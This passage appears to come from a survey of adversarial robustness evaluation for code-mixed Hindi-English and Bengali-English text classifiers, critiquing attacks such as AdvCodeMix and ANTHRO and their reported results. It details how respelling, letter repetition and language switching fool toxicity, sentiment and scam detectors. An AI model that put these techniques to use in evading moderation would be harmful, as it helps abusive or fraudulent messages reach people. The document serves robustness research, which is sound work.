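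The number of queries is how many times the attacker submits a message to the classifier. A search like the one in *AdvCodeMix* submits the original message, then one version for each of its $n$ words, with that word masked. It then tries up to three altered forms of each of the $k$ words it may change, for a total of at most $1 + n + 3k$ distinct queries. For a 12-word message, this is 19 queries with a limit of two words and 37 with a limit of eight. Nineteen queries take almost no time on the researcher's own computer, but on a social network they could require 19 posts.

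Das and colleagues report time per message instead of the number of queries. Time is hard to compare across studies because it depends on the hardware and on how long the attack takes to generate the altered words. Averages also depend on whether they include failed searches, which tend to be the longest. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models that make decisions about text and images, averages over all completed searches, successful or not.

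### When two success rates are comparable

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues showed how much an attack's success rate depends on what it is allowed to change. They kept the search from TextFooler, the word-replacement attack that Lent later adapted, but tightened its rules. Replacement words had to be much closer to the originals, the whole sentence had to stay closer too, and a grammar checker rejected any change that added an error. Against BERT classifiers on five English datasets, the success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

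They then compared two searches under the same rules, using a BERT classifier of English film reviews. TextFooler's search is greedy and changes one word at a time, whereas a genetic search keeps many candidate sentences and recombines the best ones.

| Rules | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| Loose | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
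| Strict | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

TextFooler's original paper reported a higher success rate than the paper on the genetic attack. Morris and colleagues traced the difference to TextFooler's looser rules rather than a better search. Changing the rules shifted the success rate by about 80 percentage points, while changing the search shifted it by at most 4.

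Success rates on code-mixed text are hard to compare when attacks are allowed different kinds of changes. One attack might only respell words by sound, while another can also repeat letters or swap a Hindi word for an English one. If the second has a higher success rate, its search may be better or it may just have more options. The limit on how many words an attack can change also matters, because an attack allowed to change eight words can do anything it could do with two. So does the limit on queries. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* points out that a smaller query budget leaves accuracy higher, and it sets no limit so that defences are tested under the hardest conditions.

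For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the budget instead of reporting a single number. The curve should never fall as the budget grows, and it should reach 100% with a large enough budget. However, a respelling attack limited to a fixed list of interchangeable letters can run out of options, so its curve may level off below 100% even if the search works perfectly.

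Studies that use several attacks should count a message as vulnerable if at least one attack succeeds, as *DecisionRobust* does. Suppose a second attack on the 100 messages flips 30 of the 80 correct ones, and 15 of those had survived the first attack. Together the attacks flip 55, which leaves an accuracy of 25%. Reporting only the stronger attack would give 40%. *DecisionRobust* also submits each unchanged request eight times and tries four ordinary paraphrases to measure how many answers change without any attack. This comparison matters most for large language models used as classifiers, because they can give different answers to the same message, whereas a fine-tuned BERT model normally gives the same label every time.

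### Random noise and deliberate search

Some studies add random typos or respellings to a test set and call the result robustness. This measures average-case performance. An attack aims for the worst case, which can be very different:

$$A_{avg} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Pr_{x' \sim R(x_i)}[F(x') = y_i] \qquad A_{worst} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbb{1}[F(x') = y_i]$$

Here $B(x_i)$ is the set of versions that the rules allow, and $R(x_i)$ is a way of picking one at random. For example, the Hindi sentence "Ye jaruri hai" from the *Bollyrics* paper has 64 romanized spellings. If a classifier mislabels just one of them, its average-case accuracy on that sentence is 63/64, or about 98%, when every spelling is equally likely, but its worst-case accuracy is 0.

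*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) is an average-case study. It applies each kind of character change to every test item, up to a maximum number per item, without searching for the most damaging change. This is the right way to estimate how a classifier will handle everyday spelling, provided the random changes resemble what people type, but it can't rule out rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

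Worst-case accuracy is usually impossible to compute exactly, because a 12-word message with three spellings per word has more than 500,000 versions. An attack tries only some of them, so accuracy after attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a better search can only lower that limit.

### Direct attacks and transfer tests

A direct attack searches for adversarial examples by querying the classifier being evaluated. In a transfer test, researchers find adversarial examples using one classifier and then test them on another. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) calls this static evaluation. If the second classifier correctly labels 28 of the 40 successful messages from the running example, the transfer success rate is 12/40, or 30%. The second classifier may be more robust than the first, or it may have different weak points that a direct attack would find.

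*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) builds a transfer test for Tibetan, another low-resource language. Its robustness score is a model's average accuracy over several sets of ready-made adversarial texts. Running these fixed sets takes little compute, and every new model is tested on the same texts. But the score measures how well a model handles attacks made against older models, so a model can score high and still be easy to attack directly.

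Transfer tests are also unfair to the classifier used in the search. In the example, the first classifier scores 0% on the 40 successful messages because the attacker kept only the messages this classifier got wrong. Any other classifier will score at least as well on them. A fair comparison requires attacking each classifier separately or using examples built against a third model.

Whether a test reuses old adversarial messages or creates new ones matters most when evaluating a defence. Suppose a developer adds a spelling normalizer in front of the classifier. Rerunning the old messages shows only whether the normalizer undoes their respellings, but an attacker who can query the whole system will look for respellings that the normalizer misses or converts to the wrong word. Carlini and colleagues call an attack designed around the defence an adaptive attack, and consider tests without one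 of very limited use.

Transferred examples are still a useful check on the direct attack. If they fool the defended classifier more often than the direct attack does, the direct attack has probably missed examples that exist.

### Whether the meaning and label survive

If an attack turns an offensive message into a harmless one, it hasn't exposed an error. Suppose Hindi-English speakers read the altered messages from the 40 successful attacks and decide that the original label no longer fits 10 of them. The success rate among correctly classified messages falls from 50% to 30/80, or 37.5%, and accuracy after attack rises to 50%. *DecisionRobust* reports a "label-consistent" success rate to account for such label changes.

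*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports the largest check of this kind. In the study, 378 people judged whether English reviews were positive or negative. Some reviews were unaltered, and the rest had been altered by one of nine word-replacement attacks. Participants correctly labelled 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. Some of the 28% error rate on altered texts is therefore ordinary disagreement, and the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. Participants correctly labelled 87.5% of the texts from one attack but only 55.4% from each of two others, which is close to guessing.

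Participants thought a computer had altered 60% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21% of the originals. Changing more words made texts look more suspicious but didn't significantly affect how often people chose the correct label. A low perturbation ratio (the share of words changed) is therefore poor evidence that a text's original label is still correct.

Dyrmishi and colleagues excluded character-level attacks, arguing that people easily notice misspellings and spell-checkers can reverse them. Neither reason applies well to romanized Hindi or Bengali, because readers are used to seeing "valo" for "bhalo" and there is no standard spelling for a checker to restore. Respellings may therefore look more natural than word replacements do in English, but this needs testing with readers of code-mixed messages.

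The wording of the question put to human raters also matters. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences "similar" because only a few words differ, even when the meaning has changed. They instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the minimum. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. *AdvCodeMix* asked volunteers to rate similarity. A stricter check would show people who speak both languages the altered message alone and ask them to label it, then show them both versions and ask whether the meaning was preserved.

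### Why similarity scores are unreliable on romanized text

Human ratings are slow to collect, so many attacks on English text use an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a vector. The attack compares the original and altered sentences by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

and rejects any change that scores below a threshold. The stricter version of TextFooler, for example, required 0.98. A threshold like this is only meaningful if the model's scores follow human judgements, and on romanized text they may not.

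Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gap*, tested this on text that four large language models had generated in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Each model was asked to rewrite 142 English question-and-answer pairs in the romanized language. Sharma and colleagues scored each result against the English original with BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model, and with BERTScore, which compares texts token by token, here using mBERT. One native speaker per language also rated 72 of the responses.

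GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had almost identical BGE-M3 averages, 0.790 and 0.786, but the native speakers rated GPT-5.5 higher, at 10.73 out of 12 against 9.30. Sharma and colleagues say BGE-M3 underestimated the difference 357-fold. That figure means little, because the two scales have no common unit and the raters saw a small selection chosen to include failures.

Their examples of individual failures are stronger evidence. When Qwen3.5-35B ignored the task and returned the English text unchanged, it scored a perfect 1.000 on both metrics, while its genuine romanized Telugu averaged only 0.67. Across Qwen's outputs, BERTScore correlated at 0.955 with the share of English words left in the text, so it mostly measured how much English remained. The two metrics also differed by more than 0.15 on 44% of responses.

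The study gives good reason to doubt similarity filters for code-mixed attacks. If a similarity score depends heavily on the English words, changing "acha hai" to "acha nai" in a mostly English message may barely lower the score. However, the study didn't test respellings or code-mixed questions, and comparing English with romanized Hindi is a different task from comparing two spellings of one Hindi message.

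A similarity filter may also make the opposite error and reject valid attacks. If a respelling makes a classifier built on mBERT mislabel a text, it may also make a similarity score built on mBERT too low. The filter would then discard valid attacks that had succeeded, and the classifier would look more robust than it is.

Using a large language model as the judge doesn't clearly solve the problem. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a model judged whether altered prompts kept their meaning. On 150 examples, it agreed with each of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.68 and 0.64) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.63). But on romanized text, Sharma and colleagues found that a language model's ratings differed from the native speakers' by about 4 points out of 12 on average. Researchers should compare an automatic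 judge with human ratings of Hindi-English or Bengali-English text before using it on that kind of text.

### Testing one message in several forms

Studies of script and spelling often use the same message in several forms, as *BanglaShield* does with its Bengali prompts. Each message then serves as its own control, so differences in topic or difficulty can't explain a difference between the forms. The analysis should group the forms by message.

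Suppose a classifier reads 100 Hindi-English messages with the Hindi words in Devanagari and gets 80 right, then reads fully romanized versions and gets 70 right:

| | Romanized version right | Romanized version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari version right | 65 | 15 |
| Devanagari version wrong | 5 | 15 |

McNemar's test uses only the messages whose result changed. If $b$ is the number right only in the first form and $c$ the number right only in the second,

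$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(15 - 5)^2}{15 + 5} = 5.0$$

which gives $p \approx 0.025$. With so few changed messages, an exact version is safer. It asks how likely a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would be if each changed message were equally likely to go either way, and gives $p \approx 0.041$. Had 30 messages been right only in Devanagari and 20 only in romanized form, the accuracies would still be 80% and 70%. But $\chi^2$ would be 2.0 and $p$ about 0.16, so the difference could easily be chance. The two accuracies alone don't distinguish these cases.

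A bootstrap interval shows how large the difference might be. The researcher draws 100 messages at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats and keeping both forms of each message together, and computes the difference in accuracy. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the table above, it runs from roughly 1 to 19 points. If each message has several respellings, the researcher must draw each message with all of its respellings, because treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

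Intervals are also useful for attack results. A success rate of 50% on 80 messages has a 95% interval of about 39% to 61%. McNemar's test shouldn't be used to compare a classifier's labels before and after a searched attack. The attack is designed only to turn right answers into wrong ones, so $c$ is 0 and almost any attack will produce a significant result. The test is suitable for comparing two classifiers, or one classifier with and without a defence, on the same messages after a direct attack on each.

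### Consistency across pairs

The same table gives two measures of consistency. The classifier labels both forms correctly for 65 messages. It gives both forms the same label for 80 messages, because with only two labels, the 15 messages it mislabels in both forms also get matching labels. The second measure, stability, can be misleading because a classifier that labels every message harmless is perfectly stable.

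Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, use the stricter measure on pairs with different correct labels. Their test for Hindi-English misogyny detection has 416 artificial sentences, most of which form 163 minimal pairs. In one kind of pair, the first sentence reports someone calling a woman a slur, which they label misogynistic, and the second uses the same slur to say that calling a woman this is wrong. For $P$ pairs with members $x_a$ and $x_b$,

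$$\text{pair consistency} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \mathbb{1}[F(x_{a,j}) = y_{a,j}] \times \mathbb{1}[F(x_{b,j}) = y_{b,j}]$$

A classifier that reacts only to the slur gets one sentence in each of these pairs right, so its accuracy is 50% and its pair consistency is 0.

On the 72 slur pairs, the best of five simple non-transformer classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.928 but a consistency of 0.82. Some of that gap is expected, since one wrong sentence makes the whole pair count as wrong. But the two figures can't both be overall results for the same 144 sentences. Each wrong sentence affects only one pair, so an accuracy of 0.928 would leave consistency at 0.856 or higher. Yadav and Bhardwaj probably averaged accuracy over test groups of different sizes. The results for all 416 sentences are better evidence that consistency is a useful measure, because two classifiers with similar accuracies,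 0.847 and 0.825, had consistencies of 0.712 and 0.589.

These pairs have different labels, so they test whether a classifier misses changes that should alter its prediction, while respelled pairs test whether it changes its prediction when the label should stay the same. A defence that makes a classifier less sensitive to small differences could improve results on respelled pairs and worsen them on pairs with different labels, so it makes sense to test both. However, the sentences come from 40 templates by one team and provide little evidence of how often such errors occur in real posts.

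Yadav and Bhardwaj also show how clean accuracy can be inflated. In a public dataset of 500 Hindi-English comments, someone had replaced the slurs with placeholders, and checking only for a placeholder was enough to label every comment correctly. Even without the placeholders, three simple classifiers scored a perfect macro-F1 when random splitting put comments from the same template in both the training and test data. When each template appeared in only one of the two, average scores for the classifiers tested ranged from 0.66 to 0.93. Paired spelling tests carry the same risk. If "acha hai" is in the training data and "achha hai" is in the test data, the classifier may get the label right by recognizing the message rather than by handling the new spelling.

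### What a study should report

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist mechanically, and no list can make a weak attack strong. For code-mixed classifiers, a reader needs at least the following to interpret a result:

- The language pair, the scripts, and whether people or a program wrote the romanized text.
- The number of messages, how many the classifier got right before the attack, and how many of those it got wrong afterwards, for each label. Anyone can then work out all three success rates.
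- The changes that the attack may make, its limits on words and queries, and whether it sees probabilities or only labels.
- Results at several word limits, with the average number of queries including failed searches.
- Whether the attack was direct or transferred and, for a defence, whether the attacker could query the whole defended system.
- The share of successful examples that kept their label according to people who read both languages, with the number of raters and their agreement.
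- An interval for each main result, and a paired test for any claim that one classifier or written form does better than another.
- The altered messages themselves, so that other researchers can check whether "p0re xbo" still reads as Bengali.

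## Attacks that respell words

*AdvCodeMix* takes its search method from earlier attacks on English such as TextFooler, which alter the most important words one at a time until the label changes. These attacks differ mainly in the edits they make. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (2024), a paper about Tibetan, classifies DeepWordBug (2018) as an attack that edits characters and TextFooler as one that replaces whole words. *TextBugger* (2018) can also edit characters, for instance by swapping two neighbouring letters, which looks like a typing error. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), one well-chosen character swap per text cut BERT's accuracy on English sentiment from 90.3% to 64.1%.

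Das and colleagues argue that these edits don't suit code-mixed text. Synonyms are hard to find for words from two languages, no language model was available to check whether a replacement fits, and randomly changing letters usually turns a romanized word into nonsense. They therefore kept the search but designed new edits.

### How the search chooses and changes words

The attack first measures token importance by replacing each word in turn with an "unknown" token. For a message $x$ with correct label $y$, let $p_c(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to label $c$, let $x_{\setminus i}$ be the message with word $i$ masked, and let $\hat{y}_i$ be the label that the classifier gives to the masked message. The importance of word $i$ is

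$$S_i = \begin{cases} p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus i}) & \text{if } \hat{y}_i = y \\ \left[p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus i})\right] + \left[p_{\hat{y}_i}(x_{\setminus i}) - p_{\hat{y}_i}(x)\right] & \text{if } \hat{y}_i \neq y \end{cases}$$

The first line is the drop in the correct label's probability. When masking the word changes the predicted label, the second line adds the new label's gain in probability, which ranks such words higher. The attack then takes the $k$ highest-scoring words.

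For each of these words it tries three changes in a fixed order:

1. **Phonetic letter groups.** A dictionary lists groups of one to three letters that people use interchangeably, such as "pha" and "f" or "au" and "ow". This turns the Hindi "gajab" ("surprising") into "gazb".
2. **Repeated letters.** A second dictionary lists the letters that people most often repeat on social media. The Hindi "mafi" ("pardon") becomes "mafii".
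3. **Language switch.** A small neural network translates the word into the other language, so that "byaah" becomes "wedding".

All three depend on the word's language, so another neural network first tags each word as English, Hindi or Bengali. The switch comes last because the other two alter only part of a word.

The attack resubmits the message after each change and stops successfully if the classifier returns a wrong label. If none of the three changes to a word works, the attack keeps the one that lowered the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word. It fails if it has tried all $k$ words without getting a wrong label.

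The pseudocode sets the best drop in the correct label's probability to −1 before trying each word. A probability can't rise by a full 1, so every change beats that starting value, and the attack always keeps one of the three changes, even if all of them made the correct label more likely. Leaving the word alone would sometimes make the attack stronger and the text easier to read.

### A worked search

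Suppose a three-label classifier reads "yeh film bahut achi thi" ("this film was very good") and the attack is allowed to change two words. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Word masked | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| yeh | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| film | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| bahut | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
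| achi | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| thi | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Without "achi", the classifier returns "neutral", so the second line of the formula applies and the score is $(0.70 - 0.30) + (0.55 - 0.20) = 0.75$. The attack picks "achi" first and then "bahut".

The attack first replaces "achi" with "achee", which lowers the score for "positive" to 0.52, then tries "achii" (0.61) and "good" (0.74). The label is still "positive" after each replacement, so the attack keeps "achee", which gives the lowest score. Next it changes "bahut" to "bahoot". With both respellings, "positive" scores 0.41 and "neutral" 0.45, so the attack stops. It used 10 queries: one for the original, five for the masked versions, three for "achi" and one for "bahut". The maximum was $1 + n + 3k = 1 + 5 + 6 = 12$.

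The search takes little compute because it is greedy, meaning it fixes one form of a word before moving to the next and never goes back. Eight words with four possible forms each (the original and three changes) make $4^8 = 65{,}536$ versions of a message, and the attack tries at most 24 of them after the ranking. It also ranks the words only once, although changing "achi" may well alter how much "bahut" matters.

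### Results on five classifiers

Das and colleagues trained five sentiment classifiers on 13,845 Hindi-English and 3,206 Bengali-English messages. Two combine a recurrent network with convolutional layers (Bi-LSTM-CNN and Bi-GRU-CNN). The others are a plain transformer, a convolutional network that reads single characters (char-CNN), and mBERT. The table shows F1 before and after the attack, with the attack limited to two, four or eight words.

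| Classifier | Hindi-English: before | 2 words | 4 words | 8 words | Bengali-English: before | 2 words | 4 words | 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM-CNN | 0.880 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 0.285 | 0.897 | 0.715 | 0.483 | 0.330 |
| Bi-GRU-CNN | 0.905 | 0.542 | 0.372 | 0.302 | 0.893 | 0.726 | 0.508 | 0.350 |
| Transformer | 0.874 | 0.558 | 0.450 | 0.381 | 0.898 | 0.685 | 0.473 | 0.315 |
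| char-CNN | 0.871 | 0.544 | 0.395 | 0.334 | 0.860 | 0.619 | 0.496 | 0.419 |
| mBERT | 0.892 | 0.720 | 0.581 | 0.482 | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.701 | 0.516 |

mBERT held up best at every limit in both language pairs, but with eight words its F1 still fell by nearly half. Das and colleagues credit its multilingual pretraining and its subword tokenizer. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't tell them apart because mBERT is the only one of the five for which they cite either.

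They also call char-CNN more robust than the remaining three, arguing that a respelled word can't fall outside the vocabulary of a model that takes letters as input. The table only partly supports this. On Hindi-English, char-CNN has a lower F1 than the plain transformer at all three limits. On Bengali-English, it does worst of all five at the two-word limit and outperforms the transformer only at four and eight.

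The abstract reports reductions in F1 of nearly 51% for Bengali-English and 53% for Hindi-English, but these are average drops in points at the eight-word limit. Relative to the classifiers' original scores, F1 fell by about 57% and 60%, so the abstract understates the damage. Eight words are two thirds of an average Hindi-English message in this dataset, so the conclusion that the attack succeeds with "a very low percentage" of changed words doesn't describe these results. At a two-word limit, the average drops are 18 points for Bengali-English and 31 for Hindi-English.

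The success rates need further correction because they probably include messages that the classifier had already got wrong. The paper doesn't confirm this, but we can estimate the effect by using F1 in place of accuracy. mBERT's success rate on Bengali-English with two words is 15.8%. Before the attack it was wrong on about 8.7% of messages, so more than half of the counted successes may be earlier mistakes. The attack would then have flipped about $(0.158 - 0.087)/0.913 \approx 8\%$ of the messages that mBERT originally got right. With eight words, the same calculation lowers the reported rates from 49.5% to roughly 43% on Hindi-English and from 43.7% to roughly 38% on Bengali-English.

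Das and colleagues also say the attack is faster than conventional ones because it looks up respellings in a table. It took between 0.3 and 2 seconds per message, depending on the classifier and the limit. They didn't time any other attack, and two of the steps, language tagging and translation, run their own neural networks.

### Which changes work, and how they look

A study of the three changes would normally run the attack with each one alone. The "ablation study" in *AdvCodeMix* instead gives the share of vocabulary words that each change can alter at all:

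| Change | Hindi-English | Bengali-English |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetic letter groups | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| Repeated letters | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| Language switch | 87.0% | 79.9% |

These figures show that the attack rarely runs out of changes to try, but they don't show which changes fool a classifier. Das and colleagues nevertheless describe phonetic letter groups as the most effective change for Hindi-English, which is wrong even on their own measure, where repeated letters score higher.

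The published samples also don't match the description of the method, in which repetition is supposed to repeat one letter once. In the samples, "use" becomes "useeee", "fan" becomes "fnnn" and "plz" becomes "pzzz", so the program sometimes adds several letters and overwrites others. Another edit changes "cal" to "call", which makes the word easier to read.

The word limit is also looser than it sounds. One Bengali-English sample, generated to attack char-CNN with a limit of two words, changes "vai" to "voi" in all four places where it occurs and also respells "plz" and "jabo". In total, it alters three different words, which fill 6 of the message's 13 positions. If the program often does this, the two-word results involve far more altered text than the limit suggests.

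Volunteers rated similarity on a scale from 0 (most similar) to 4 (least), and the average ratings run from 0.08 to 1.04. Of the 30 averages, 21 are multiples of 1/24, such as 0.2083 and 0.2917. That pattern would be very unlikely if each average came from hundreds of ratings, and it suggests that many of them rest on about 24. Individual ratings are also hard to reconcile. A Bengali-English film review with "conventttonal" for "conventional" and "Eaaa" for "Eta" scored 3.125, close to the worst possible, while the message ending in "p0re xbo" scored 0.2, although the damage looks much the same.

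### Phonetic respelling alone

*Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* comes closer to an ablation. Its attack on BERT and RoBERTa uses only the phonetic letter groups from *AdvCodeMix*, without repeated letters or language switches, and respells words until the predicted label changes. All the results are for Hindi-English.

| Classifier and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct labels lost | Words changed |
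|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 67.9% | 37.9% | 44% | 47% |
| BERT, offensive language | 84.1% | 49.1% | 42% | 53% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 64.9% | 38.3% | 41% | 45% |
| RoBERTa, offensive language | 82.9% | 54.5% | 34% | 55% |

Phonetic respelling is therefore enough to flip a third or more of the labels that these models get right. However, the attack changed about half the words on average, and most of the labels still stayed the same. The attack also respells English words. In one negative comment about a film, respelling "movie" as "moovee" contributed to a "neutral" label.

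The method needs a separate dictionary of letter groups for each script, and someone who knows the language has to write it. This limits the framework, which Das and colleagues present as suitable for any code-mixed data, with or without transliteration. In the 2023 study, the team couldn't run the attack on a Bengali-English dataset for aggression detection because some of the Bengali words are in Bengali script, for which no such dictionary existed.

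Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, did this for native scripts, with the help of linguists. They attacked four models in 12 Indian languages with almost the same search. It ranks words by the same formula, then replaces one letter per word. The phonetic version swaps a short vowel for its long counterpart, a consonant for another made at the same place in the mouth (such as *p* and *ph*), or one s-like sound for another. Another version uses letters that look alike, such as घ and ध in Devanagari, and a third picks replacement letters at random. For sentiment, averaged over the languages, accuracy fell as follows:

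| Model | Before | Phonetic | Look-alike | Random | Words changed (phonetic) | Queries (phonetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERT | 0.937 | 0.276 | 0.462 | 0.194 | 17.8% | 39 |
| MuRIL | 0.855 | 0.189 | 0.234 | 0.101 | 12.3% | 32 |
| XLM-R | 0.814 | 0.237 | 0.373 | 0.176 | 10.3% | 28 |
| mBERT | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.208 | 0.082 | 7.7% | 21 |

The phonetic attack turned between 71% and 78% of each model's correct labels into wrong ones. The models differed more in how much the attacker had to change. Fooling IndicBERT, a model built for Indian languages, took more than twice as many altered words as fooling mBERT. Random letters did the most damage, so an attacker who wants natural-looking text has to accept a somewhat less effective attack.

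This attack lowered accuracy far more than the ones on romanized text while changing far fewer words, probably in part because it tests more candidates. Ghosh and colleagues try every permitted substitution at every letter of a word, whereas the code-mixed attack generates a single phonetic version. Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that phonetic changes work better than look-alike letters because more of them are available. If so, the code-mixed results reflect a narrow search as much as the models' resistance, and trying more romanized variants would lower accuracy further. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also use different data and models.

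### Respellings that people really use

The dictionaries behind these attacks contain respellings that researchers think people use. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected respellings that people had actually written. They extracted over 600,000 variants from 18.3 million English texts, many of them hateful or abusive, by grouping words that sound alike and differ by only a few letters. Their attack, ANTHRO, uses the familiar greedy search but draws its replacements from this collection.

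They then checked how many of each attack's respellings of offensive words appear in real comments. For Reddit, they used five common insults and counted a respelling only if at least 50 people had used it. For news sites, they used more than 3,000 words and 34 million comments. The success rates in the table are averages over three datasets of toxic, hateful and bullying comments, and include only texts that the classifier originally got right.

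| Attack | Respellings found on Reddit | Found in news comments | Success against BERT | Success against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.3% | 58% | 44% |
| TextBugger | 52% | 7% | 83% | 79% |
| ANTHRO | 82% | 56% | 75% | 85% |

Restricting the attack to spellings found in real text lowered its success rate slightly against BERT and not at all against RoBERTa. Part of ANTHRO's advantage on RoBERTa comes from capital letters, which affect RoBERTa's input but not the input to this version of BERT. The higher rates in the abstract, 83% and 91%, are for a version that combines ANTHRO's respellings with TextBugger's.

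Human raters compared pairs of altered texts, one from ANTHRO and one from *TextBugger*, that had both fooled BERT. They preferred ANTHRO's texts both for keeping the meaning and for looking human-written. They found "stuupid" and "dummb" believable, but not "sutpid" or "dub".

Le and colleagues also tested Perspective, a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity, on 200 toxic texts. They report its precision, but since all the texts were toxic, the figure is presumably the share that the service caught. Replacing a quarter of the words with random human respellings lowered it only from 0.95 to 0.90, and replacing half lowered it to 0.82. Searching human and TextBugger respellings for ones that would fool the service lowered it to 0.12.

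All of this is in English, and Le and colleagues warn that their sound-matching method may not work in other languages. A collection for romanized Hindi or Bengali would make the code-mixed attacks much more convincing. The nearest evidence comes from Roman Urdu, which shares much of its everyday vocabulary with Hindi. *Analysing Emergent Users' Text Messages Data and Exploring its Benefits* (2018) labelled spelling variants in real text messages. Most of the words that varied had two spellings, a few had as many as 20, and the same person could spell a word differently at different times. In about 90% of cases, the variants differed by an added or dropped vowel, "h" or "n".

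By that standard, "mafii" is an ordinary variant and "bhalo" to "valo" is a rarer kind, at least in Urdu (Bengali writers may well differ). "Clll" for "cal" resembles neither. An attack limited to adding or dropping vowels, "h" and "n" would be easy to build and would cover most of the variation in those messages. Its success rate would be a better measure of everyday risk than the eight-word results.

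Random misspellings do much less harm than chosen ones in other languages too. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history by finding pairs of words that differ by one letter. They inserted these misspellings at random into test sets in six languages, including Hindi in Devanagari, and tested nine multilingual models. Averaged across tasks and languages, the models lost 2.3 to 4.3 points. These averages include a name-recognition task with simulated typos, because Wikipedia editors rarely misspell names.

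With misspellings in 9% of Hindi words, mBERT lost 3.0 points and XLM-R 3.5 at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both lost about 0.7 points at intent classification, which means recognizing what a user wants from a voice assistant. Of the two tasks, intent classification is more like sorting messages by sentiment or offence, but the models scored over 98% on it and may have been confident enough that misspellings rarely changed their predictions. On average, scores fell most in English, probably because more of the errors inserted there were in nouns and verbs. The results support using these models on text with occasional typos, but not relying on them against an attacker.

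### Scam texts in English and Swahili

Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, studied phishing by text message (smishing), which attackers use, for example, to steal the PIN of a mobile-money account. Their dataset has 27,037 messages in English and Swahili, of which only 356 are scams. They measured damage by a Robustness Degradation Ratio (RDR), the drop in F1 divided by F1 on clean text. On this scale, mBERT's results in *AdvCodeMix* with eight words are 0.46 for Hindi-English and 0.44 for Bengali-English.

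The researchers asked Gemini, Google's language model, to alter the messages in three ways. Character obfuscation replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, inserts invisible characters, or misspells words. Structural changes add or remove spaces and move punctuation. Code-switching translates key phrases into the other language. When Gemini applied these changes without targeting particular words, mBERT and XLM-R lost less than 3% of their F1. The researchers then aimed the changes at the 3, 6 or 10 tokens that received the most attention in the model's last layer. With 10 tokens the results were:

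| Change | mBERT: F1 | mBERT: RDR | XLM-R: F1 | XLM-R: RDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.943 | | 0.957 | |
| Character obfuscation | 0.800 | 0.15 | 0.734 | 0.23 |
| Structural changes | 0.639 | 0.32 | 0.621 | 0.35 |
| Code-switching | 0.918 | 0.03 | 0.905 | 0.05 |

Breaking up words did more harm than disguising letters, which makes sense for models that split text at spaces before cutting words into pieces. Two classifiers based on word statistics, a random forest and XGBoost, almost stopped detecting scams under obfuscation (RDR of 0.95 and 0.99), although the attack on them wasn't limited to 10 tokens.

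These figures probably understate the worst case. Attention weights are an unreliable guide to what drives a prediction, as Chiuseni and colleagues acknowledge, and the attack doesn't try alternatives and keep the most damaging one. It also needs access to the model's internals, so it isn't a black-box attack. The study gives no separate result for respelling because its character obfuscation combines misspellings with invisible characters and foreign letters.

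Chiuseni and colleagues conclude that accuracy on clean text doesn't predict robustness, partly because XLM-R starts higher than mBERT and ends lower. The evidence for that reversal is weak. The test set contains about 71 scams, so the clean scores would correspond to each model catching 66, with three false alarms for mBERT and one for XLM-R. Under obfuscation and structural changes, XLM-R was also more robust than mBERT at 3 and 6 tokens and fell behind only at 10. The general warning is still sensible, but comparing these two models is a weak test of it.

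### When a respelling becomes another word

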